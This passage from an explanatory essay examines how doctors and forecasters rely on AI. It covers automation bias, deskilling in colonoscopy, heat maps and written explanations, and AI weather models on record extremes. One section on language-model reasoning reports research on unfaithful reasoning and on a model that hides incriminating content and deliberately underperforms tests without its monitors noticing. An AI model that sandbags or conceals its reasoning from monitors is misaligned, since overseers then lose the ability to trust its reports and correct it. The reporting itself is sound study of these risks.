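| **Working drug:** average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Useless drug:** average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels when they chose whom to treat and still believed the labels after 60 patients. In the first experiment, their opinions of AI in general and of this system's reliability had no measurable effect on whom they treated.

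Part of the explanation may be that following a label creates evidence that seems to support it. At the average rates, a doctor with the working drug gave it to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, and 19 of those 27 recovered. She gave it to about 17 of the "low sensitivity" patients, and 12 of those 17 recovered. The recovery rate among treated patients was about 70% in both groups, so comparing these rates would show that the labels didn't predict who would respond to the drug. But if she only counted recoveries, she saw about 19 in one group and 14 in the other, as she would expect from the labels. The totals differed only because she had treated fewer "low sensitivity" patients.

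The experiment with the working drug is weaker evidence against the doctors than it looks, however. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, a doctor couldn't rule out a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points from her own results. If she assumed that the AI had been validated on thousands of patients, she was right not to abandon it after 60. Vinas and colleagues accept that the doctors, who knew nothing else about the disease, may have been sensible to defer to the system.

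The doctors were wrong about the useless drug as well as the labels, and their error about the drug is harder to excuse. Taking both groups together, a typical doctor's results were good evidence that the drug did not improve recovery by more than about 23 points, but the doctors rated it as if it improved recovery by 47 to 68 points. The labels can't fully explain this error, because the doctors rated the drug far above zero even for patients labelled "low sensitivity".

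An earlier study by the same researchers lends some support to the objection about wrong information in general. In that study, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers hadn't explicitly attributed to AI. The comparison isn't clean, because both the participants and the description of the labels changed between the studies, but it suggests that a wrong label can mislead people whatever its source.

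Doctors in a clinic would have much more information than an invented disease and a label. The researchers also recruited the doctors through an online survey platform and relied on what they reported about their profession. On the other hand, few doctors get feedback as fast and complete as these did, because real patients often recover or worsen months later and their doctor may never hear about it.

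### Seeing the recommendation before forming a view

If people tend to follow a recommendation once they have it, one remedy is to make them commit to a view first. A Columbia University team tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where 153 primary care doctors each assessed 12 photographs of skin conditions. Some recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's suggestion along with the photograph. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

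In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, researchers counted a doctor as fully deferential if she was right only on photographs where the AI was right. Seeing the AI's suggestion first made full deference more common in most of the conditions they tested. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among doctors who also received a language model's written explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's own account of the study, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

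The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The doctors were split among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 percentage points is three or four people. The measure also counts a doctor as fully deferential if she misses both diagnoses when the AI is wrong on two photographs, even if she ignored the AI. The task was so hard that, without AI, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A doctor with that success rate who ignored the AI would have had about a 78% chance of missing both diagnoses.

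The finding that wrong suggestions hardly reduced the doctors' accuracy is also less reassuring because their accuracy started at only 11.5% and couldn't fall very far. Medical students deferred more to the suggestions on the same photographs, which suggests that experience helps.

Showing the AI's suggestion first made no clear difference to overall accuracy by the end. Xu and colleagues report that it led to worse results when the suggestion was wrong, but deferring more to the AI helps when it is usually right. This may be why the results favoured showing the model's opinion first in the trial where doctors discussed written cases with GPT-4. A hospital needs to know how often its system is wrong to choose the best order.

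### How often advice can be wrong and still help

An invented example shows how the error rate decides the matter. Suppose that right advice adds 10 points to a doctor's score on a case and wrong advice costs 30. If *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the average effect of the advice is

10 × (1 − *w*) − 30 × *w* = 10 − 40*w*.

This is zero when *w* is 0.25, so the advice helps until a quarter of it is wrong.

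| Share of advice that is wrong | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| 5% | +8 points |
| 10% | +6 points |
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | −10 points |

In general, the break-even share is the gain from right advice divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from wrong advice. In the Columbia team's other experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles, with help from an AI that was wrong on two of every 12 photographs. In the version with written explanations, right advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1, so the break-even share was about 39%. With one sixth of the advice wrong, these figures give an average gain of 7.7 points, which matches what the researchers measured.

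Those people gained from the AI even though its errors misled them badly. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the recommendations that one group received, a rate at which even quite useful advice could do more harm than good. Their result is a reason to worry about each wrong recommendation, but whether doctors should avoid ChatGPT also depends on how often its advice is wrong in practice, which researchers can't learn from errors they planted. In the Kenyan clinics, the panel found about 4% of the serious alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. With the invented gains and losses, that error rate would leave doctors more than 8 points better off.

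The effect of a wrong recommendation may also differ between an experiment and a clinic. Researchers who plant errors may choose cases that doctors would otherwise get right. If a system's own errors fall mostly on difficult cases that the doctor would have got wrong anyway, following it does less harm. But rare errors can do more harm because doctors are less likely to notice them. A doctor who sees three bad recommendations in six cases has a good chance of becoming suspicious, whereas one who has followed 50 good ones in a row may have stopped checking. The planted-error trials don't measure the size of this effect.

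A score also gives equal weight to errors of the same size, even though they can matter very differently to patients. Advice that improves the diagnosis of 95 sore throats but leads the doctor to miss one brain haemorrhage might still raise the total score substantially.

Making doctors more suspicious of advice in general helps less than one might hope. Suppose a warning makes doctors ignore half of all advice, good and bad. Right advice then adds an average of 5 points and wrong advice subtracts 15, so the break-even error rate is still 25%. At an error rate of 10%, the average benefit falls from 6 points to 3. If doctors instead learned to reject half of the wrong advice while accepting all of the right advice, the break-even error rate would rise to 40%, and the average benefit at a 10% error rate would be 7.5 points. Training therefore has to teach doctors to tell good advice from bad,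 because general wariness also leads them to reject good advice.

Doctors already ignore a lot of good advice. Medical Economics, reporting on a *JAMA* essay from August 2026, says people distrust and override algorithms in roughly 75% of studies, with the strongest effect among highly trained experts. The radiologists who gave too little weight to a chest X-ray program are an example. The same doctor can reject good advice on one case and accept bad advice on the next, so this doesn't contradict the planted-error trials. The trials in Pakistan report an overall score, so they can't show how often doctors rejected good advice.

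### Whether doctors lose the skill

Wrong recommendations could do more harm over time if doctors who use AI every day become worse at working without it. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this decline because hospitals already track how often each doctor finds abnormalities, usually as the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

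Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for spotting growths at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the program was on. The researchers compared examinations that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the program was introduced.

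Before the program arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

The study was retrospective and had no comparison centres that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the researchers couldn't fully adjust for it. The number of advanced adenomas,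 the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and were unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to a program that marks growths on the screen, and looked less carefully when it was off. This would be just as bad for patients, but carelessness is probably easier to correct than lost skill.

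A later trial in Norway didn't find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers planned the study in advance and followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

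| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the program. Their rate also looked higher afterwards than before, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients and doctors. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither lost nor gained skill.

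The Norwegian trial can't exclude a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the program was removed. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could have hidden an effect.

Both studies could also be right. The Polish measure includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one leaves out growths under 5 millimetres. If doctors got worse only at finding the smallest growths, the Polish rate would fall and the Norwegian one would not. This would fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland. The Polish doctors also kept switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether.

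*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. That is a fairer description than the one in Medical Economics, which treats loss of skill among these doctors as already documented.

If the Polish effect is real, trials may also overstate how much AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8 percentage points. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 28% with it and 22% without it. A trial that started after the introduction would find a gain of 6 points, even though the detection rate with AI is no higher than it was before. Trials can avoid this by recording how well the doctors performed before they first used AI.

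Neither study compared doctors who weighed the program's advice with doctors who simply adopted it, so Lange's claim about preserving expertise remains untested. The studies also included no doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI from the beginning. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 examinations before the trial and had already learned to find growths without a program to mark them.

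## Whether explanations show when to follow a system

Doctors gain most from a system if they can reject its wrong recommendations without also rejecting right ones. To help doctors do this, many developers attach an explanation to each output. But even a faithful explanation, one that matches what produced the output, won't help a doctor who can't tell from it that something has gone wrong.

### Scores and heat maps

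Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. The simplest method changes one input at a time. Suppose a program estimates a patient's risk of pneumonia at 30%, and the estimate falls to 22% when someone replaces her temperature with a normal one. The method attributes those 8 percentage points to her fever.

This method fails when one input can stand in for another. Suppose the program gives 30% to anyone with a fever or a cough and 5% to anyone with neither, and the patient has both. Removing either symptom alone leaves her at 30%, so both get a score of zero. A popular method called SHAP removes the inputs in every possible order and averages each one's effect. Removing the first symptom changes nothing and removing the second takes off 25 points, so each scores 12.5 on average. The scores now add up to the full 25 points, but a doctor might conclude that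 the program would have given 17.5% without the fever, when it would still have given 30%.

Heat maps apply the same idea to images. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. Another, called LIME, hides different patches of the image, records the outputs and fits a simple formula to the results. Developers add these maps to a finished program, whereas the models Rudin recommends are readable from the start.

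Researchers can test whether a map is faithful by deleting the pixels it marks and checking whether the output changes more than when they delete the same number at random. The result can mislead, because an image with holes is unlike anything the program learned from. They can also train a program to rely on something they control, such as a stamp in the corner of the image, and check whether the map marks it.

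Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested maps meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a program's output. They replaced what the program had learned with random numbers. This should completely change a faithful map, but maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Those maps largely traced the outlines of objects in the picture, so they would have looked convincing whatever the program had learned.

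A heat map also shows only where in a picture the program found evidence for its answer, without showing what that evidence was. In Rudin's example, the map for labelling a picture as a husky looks almost the same as the map for labelling the same picture as a flute.

### Clinicians who could see the fault

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians spot a faulty AI program in a 2023 trial published in *JAMA*. Clinicians in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Some predictions came from deliberately biased programs, including one that reported pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

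Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that sound predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians also saw heat maps, and the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

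The maps did reveal the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But clinicians who saw a coloured patch on a chest X-ray had to work out that the program was responding to the bones there. They also saw only a few biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. The trial ended in January 2023, and clinicians may have become more suspicious since.

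Heat maps seem to add little even when the program is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and it could have come from practice, since the neurosurgeons always saw the heat map last.

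### Reasoning that a language model writes out

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. It produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The written steps can therefore help produce the answer, unlike a heat map. But each piece also comes from a great deal of calculation inside the network, and the answer may depend on something in that calculation that does not appear in the text.

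Written reasoning is faithful if it includes the considerations that determined the answer. Researchers can check whether the written steps affect the answer by cutting the reasoning short, or inserting a mistake, and seeing whether the answer changes. They can check for omissions by introducing something that influences the answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. Researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning tended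 to be longer when it left the hint out, so reasoning that looked thorough was not a sign that it disclosed the hint's influence.

A model can misdescribe how it reached an answer and still give correct reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Anyone can check the sum that way, so the inaccurate description does no harm. But if a diagnosis depends on a hint that the model doesn't mention, a doctor can check every reason it gives without finding out about the hint.

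This problem persists in newer models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. These results make Astra's written reasoning weaker evidence of how it reached an answer, but they don't show that it misleads ordinary users.

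Future models may write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without producing text. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of the reasoning steps.

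### Which format helps doctors

Written reasons might help doctors catch an AI's errors even if they don't reflect how the AI reached its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others got GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

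| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One diagnosis, little or no explanation** | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| **Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification** | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| **One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning** | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

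Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Their conclusion holds when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, but radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong ones about as often as those who saw the reasoning. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong about different patients in different formats.

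The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. In the step-by-step group, they followed a correct diagnosis in 91% of cases when the reasoning was sound and in 94% when it was faulty.

Some of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this. But it had no significant advantage in the cases where every format gave a correct answer or every format gave a wrong one, though that comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

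Written explanations can make errors harder to catch. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with an AI's help. Those who saw a model-written explanation accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones, compared with 75.8% and 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probability for its answer. If these rates held generally, the explanation would be the better aid only when the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. Neither the explanation nor the probability measurably improved accuracy over seeing the AI's answer alone.

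### Why a convincing reason is weak evidence

Explanations may make people follow a system more often without helping them judge when to follow it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed an AI's predictions more often when they also saw a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction.

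Language models can also be very persuasive when asked to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a British policy in a text chat without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI models shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In another experiment, where people could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a model raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

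The models' advantage in changing opinions came mainly from the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, this fell to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

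A doctor reading about her own field should be harder to mislead than a member of the public reading about policy, and nobody instructs a diagnostic tool to persuade her. Most of the effect on opinions also faded within five to ten months, but that wouldn't help a doctor who acts on the advice the same afternoon.

A doctor may learn little from finding a system's reasons convincing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and its reasons convince her in 72 of those 80. If they convince her in only 6 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, she is convinced 78 times, and the system is right in 72 of those, or 92%. Being convinced is then useful evidence. But if its reasons convince her in 18 of the 20 wrong cases, she is convinced 90 times, and the system is right in 72 of those, or 80%, which is what she would have expected without reading any reasons. Reasons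 help her only if she finds them less convincing when the system is wrong, but Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued successfully for whatever position the researchers assigned.

### Accuracy on similar cases

A system can show how often it has been right on similar cases instead of giving reasons. This might help with the invented program that was right for 90% of women overall but only 50% of those with implants. A doctor who knew only the overall figure would have no reason to trust the program less for women with implants.

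*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 272 participants made better decisions when told an AI's accuracy on similar past cases, but not when told its overall accuracy. The article is about doctors, but the experiment appears to be one that *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes, which was carried out with members of the public. Participants guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a simple model on the AI's mistakes to sort these Californians into groups, then showed participants how often the AI had been right about each group.

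The two accounts don't fully agree. Behzad and colleagues write that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions compared with none. Gurney and colleagues add that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. This is puzzling because Behzad and colleagues had deliberately chosen half of the AI's errors so that its accuracy on similar people was also above 80%. In those cases, the figure gave people no reason to suspect a mistake. Showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases is promising, but it needs testing with doctors and real cases.

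A system can also show users evidence about the case itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check facts when the AI's confidence was low. Some kinds of help were the most useful when the AI was right but also the most harmful when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results, was the one form that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Users could judge that evidence without knowing how the AI had used it. A radiologist given a five-year risk score has no such evidence beyond the mammogram she has already examined.

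### The FDA's test of independent review

American law exempts some software for clinicians from the rules on medical devices if, among other things, they can review the basis of its recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current, non-binding guidance, explains the four conditions for this exemption:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
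- It works with medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a clinician's judgement rather than replacing it.
- It is intended to let the clinician review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Clairity's program analyses X-rays, so it counts as a device no matter how well anyone explains its scores. The last condition also rules out software for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a program that estimates future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other conditions. But it does intend to regulate a similar program that predicts a heart attack or other event within 24 hours.

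To make review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which inputs the software needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. They should also report the results of clinical studies and identify any groups of patients for whom the software's accuracy varies or on whom it has not been tested. The software should flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. Most of this information is about the track record and is more useful to a clinician than a heat map, because it can help her judge whether her patient resembles the ones in the studies.

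The FDA also suggests showing how the software's logic applied to the patient. The developer of an opaque model can't easily do this, and might offer a language model's written reasons instead. In its recommendations on independent review, the FDA doesn't include a test of whether such reasons are faithful. It says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask for proof that explanations help clinicians catch more errors. A developer could test this by showing clinicians deliberately wrong recommendations, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and counting how many they reject with and without the explanation.

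### Finding faults before anyone relies on the system

The strongest argument for explanations is that they help developers find faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed this when they introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its classifications to 27 students who knew some machine learning. Ten students trusted the program before they saw which parts of the pictures it had used, and three did afterwards.

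This also happens with programs that nobody sabotaged. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined programs that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Heat maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image, outside the lungs. The programs were much less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals.

A developer has advantages that the clinicians in the *JAMA* trial lacked. She can look at hundreds of maps, notice that they keep marking the text, and remove the text to test whether the program relies on it. If it does, she can fix the program before it reaches patients, and a misleading map wastes only an afternoon. She still can't approve the program just because its maps mark the lungs, since it may misread the lungs.

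Explanations can also give people grounds to contest a decision, as EU law intends, even if they don't help the official who made it. But a hospital that expects its doctors to catch errors by reading explanations should first plant errors and see whether the doctors catch them.

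## Whether forecasting skill holds in weather and climate never seen before

Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, so they can quickly build up a long track record for an opaque model and judge it by its results. But the forecasts that matter most are often for unprecedented weather, such as the first 40°C day in a country's history. A model trained on past weather may be least accurate on such days.

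### Two ways to make a forecast

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. Nobody measures temperature, wind and humidity everywhere, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) fills the gaps by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its latest short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

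A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date.

A learned model uses a neural network instead of the equations. Its developers give it the state of the atmosphere at one moment and adjust its internal numbers until its output matches the state some hours later. They usually take these examples from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather around the world. ECMWF says its learned ensemble has 229 million adjustable numbers and was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and operational analyses from 2016 to 2023. As with a program that reads mammograms, nobody can tell from those numbers why the model produced a particular result.

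Either kind of model can produce a single forecast or an ensemble, which is a set of slightly different forecasts. If 10 of the 50 forecasts in an ensemble go above 40°C, a forecaster can estimate the chance of exceeding 40°C at about 20%.

Learned models are fast once trained. ECMWF began running its AI ensemble alongside the physics-based one in July 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), the AI ensemble was up to 20% better on many measures, including surface temperature, and produced forecasts more than ten times faster with about a thousandth of the energy. But training takes a lot of energy, as CBS News points out. The AI ensemble also used a coarser grid (31 km instead of 9 km) and still needed the physics-based system for its starting analysis.

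The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced three models in December 2025: a single AI forecast, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that pools the AI ensemble with the physics-based one. The single forecast needs about 0.3% of the computing of its physics-based counterpart. It better predicts where tropical cyclones will go five or six days ahead but is somewhat worse at predicting their strength, according to NOAA (2025). In early tests the hybrid consistently beat both ensembles it combines, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). One would expect this if the two kinds of model make different mistakes.

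The US National Hurricane Center also uses AI models, including one from Google DeepMind that gave forecasters about an extra day of accuracy. But an official says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists therefore decide which models to believe and how to blend them. In Britain, according to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting*, physics remains the foundation of forecasts and severe-weather warnings, and scientists are using Google's WeatherNext 3 only in experiments. None of these centres has given up its physics-based model.

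A learned model can lose accuracy in ordinary weather if its input data change. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that this happened when ECMWF prepared an update to the system that produces its analyses, the estimates of the atmosphere from which forecasts start. The errors of ECMWF's first AI model in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. The developers removed nearly all of the loss by training the model further on data from the new system, and both updates went live together in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). They could do this because they knew about the change in advance and could measure its effect. A hospital may not know in advance that a software update will change its scanner's images, or be able to measure the effect on an AI model that reads them.

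### The record-breaking weather of 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data. They compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three leading AI models that each produce a single forecast: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai.

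The researchers divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into cells a quarter of a degree wide, about 28 km at the equator. For each cell and calendar month, they looked up the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Anything beyond these values in 2020 counted as a record. That gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate events, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of cells for days.

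Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts for record heat were too cool, by a margin that grew as temperatures further exceeded the old record. HRES had much less of this bias. The 2018 results showed the same pattern.

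Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models are structurally limited in extrapolating, as if each had a soft cap near the most extreme value it had learned for a place. Models based on physical equations have no such cap, because air obeys the same laws at 42°C as at 32°C. The researchers thought newer AI ensembles would probably have similar trouble, since they learn from the same data. They also found that the AI models tended to go wrong on the same events, so agreement among all three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models.

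Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, an Uppsala University researcher who was not involved, told Tandon that the three AI models belonged to an older generation.

### What a forecast of the average hides

Two preprints from October 2026 accept that single AI forecasts are too mild on record days but dispute the explanation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) both argue that the AI models and HRES were forecasting different things.

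An invented case shows the difference. Suppose that everything known on Monday leaves two possibilities for Thursday, a 10% chance of 42°C and a 90% chance of 36°C, in a town where the record is 40°C. The average of the possibilities is

0.1 × 42 + 0.9 × 36 = 36.6°C.

Developers usually train single-forecast models to minimise their squared errors. Suppose Thursday's high has a 90% chance of being 36°C and a 10% chance of being 42°C, which would break the record. Over many such Thursdays, a forecast of 36.6°C has an average squared error of 3.24, compared with 3.60 for a forecast of 36°C and 32.4 for one of 42°C. Training therefore pushes the model towards 36.6°C, a temperature that will not occur. Anyone reading that forecast would think the record was safe, although the forecast may reflect the odds exactly.

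When the record is broken, the forecast is 5.4°C too low. If the less likely outcome had been 45°C, the average would have been 36.9°C and the forecast 8.1°C too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, in general, even an ideal forecast of the average is too low, on average, for outcomes above a chosen threshold, and that raising the threshold never makes the shortfall smaller. Errors that grow with the size of the record therefore do not prove that there is a cap.

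Some practical evidence supports blaming the training target. In 2026 the NWS, NOAA's forecasting service, replaced the squared-error measure it had used to train its AI model and made other training changes. It reports better forecasts of cyclone strength and less blurring.

But the argument about averages doesn't fully explain the success of HRES. Suppose HRES picked one of the two possibilities at random, with the right odds. Over 1,000 such Thursdays, it would forecast about 100 records, which is the right number, while forecasting the average would predict none. Only about 10 of those 100 forecasts would be for the right days, though. On the days when the record was broken, HRES's forecasts would also average 36.6°C, no closer to the truth than the forecast of the average.

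If HRES was more accurate on record days, then either it must have had better information about which days would be hot, its forecasts must have run hot in general, or the researchers must have measured its errors in a more favourable way. Wessel and colleagues found that for heat records in 2022, HRES was hotter than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time, which is too often for a random pick from that ensemble.

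### Scoring a probability

Both preprints compare ensembles with ensembles, which avoids comparing an average with a single run. This requires a way to score probabilities, because one day's weather can't show whether a forecast of a 10% chance was right.

The **Brier score** measures forecasts of whether something will happen. It is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 on a day when the record falls and 0.01 on a day when it doesn't. If the record falls on one Thursday in ten, the average is 0.09.

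The Brier score takes no account of how far the temperature goes past the record. The **threshold-weighted CRPS** (continuous ranked probability score) does. It takes every temperature above the threshold, calculates the Brier score for exceeding that temperature, and adds up the results:

∫ (*p*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*, from the threshold upwards,

where *p*(*z*) is the forecast probability of exceeding temperature *z*, and *o*(*z*) is 1 if the actual temperature exceeded it and 0 otherwise. The ordinary CRPS does the same for all temperatures.

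In the invented town, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of 42°C is also giving a 10% chance of exceeding every temperature between 40°C and 42°C. On a record day, she scores 0.81 at each temperature across those two degrees, or 1.62 in total. On other days she scores 0.02. Four forecasts, each repeated over ten Thursdays on which the record falls once, compare as follows:

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average threshold-weighted CRPS |
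|---|---|---|
| 36.6°C for certain | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10% chance of 42°C, otherwise 36°C | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 10% chance of 44°C, otherwise 36°C | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 50% chance of 42°C, otherwise 36°C | 0.25 | 0.50 |

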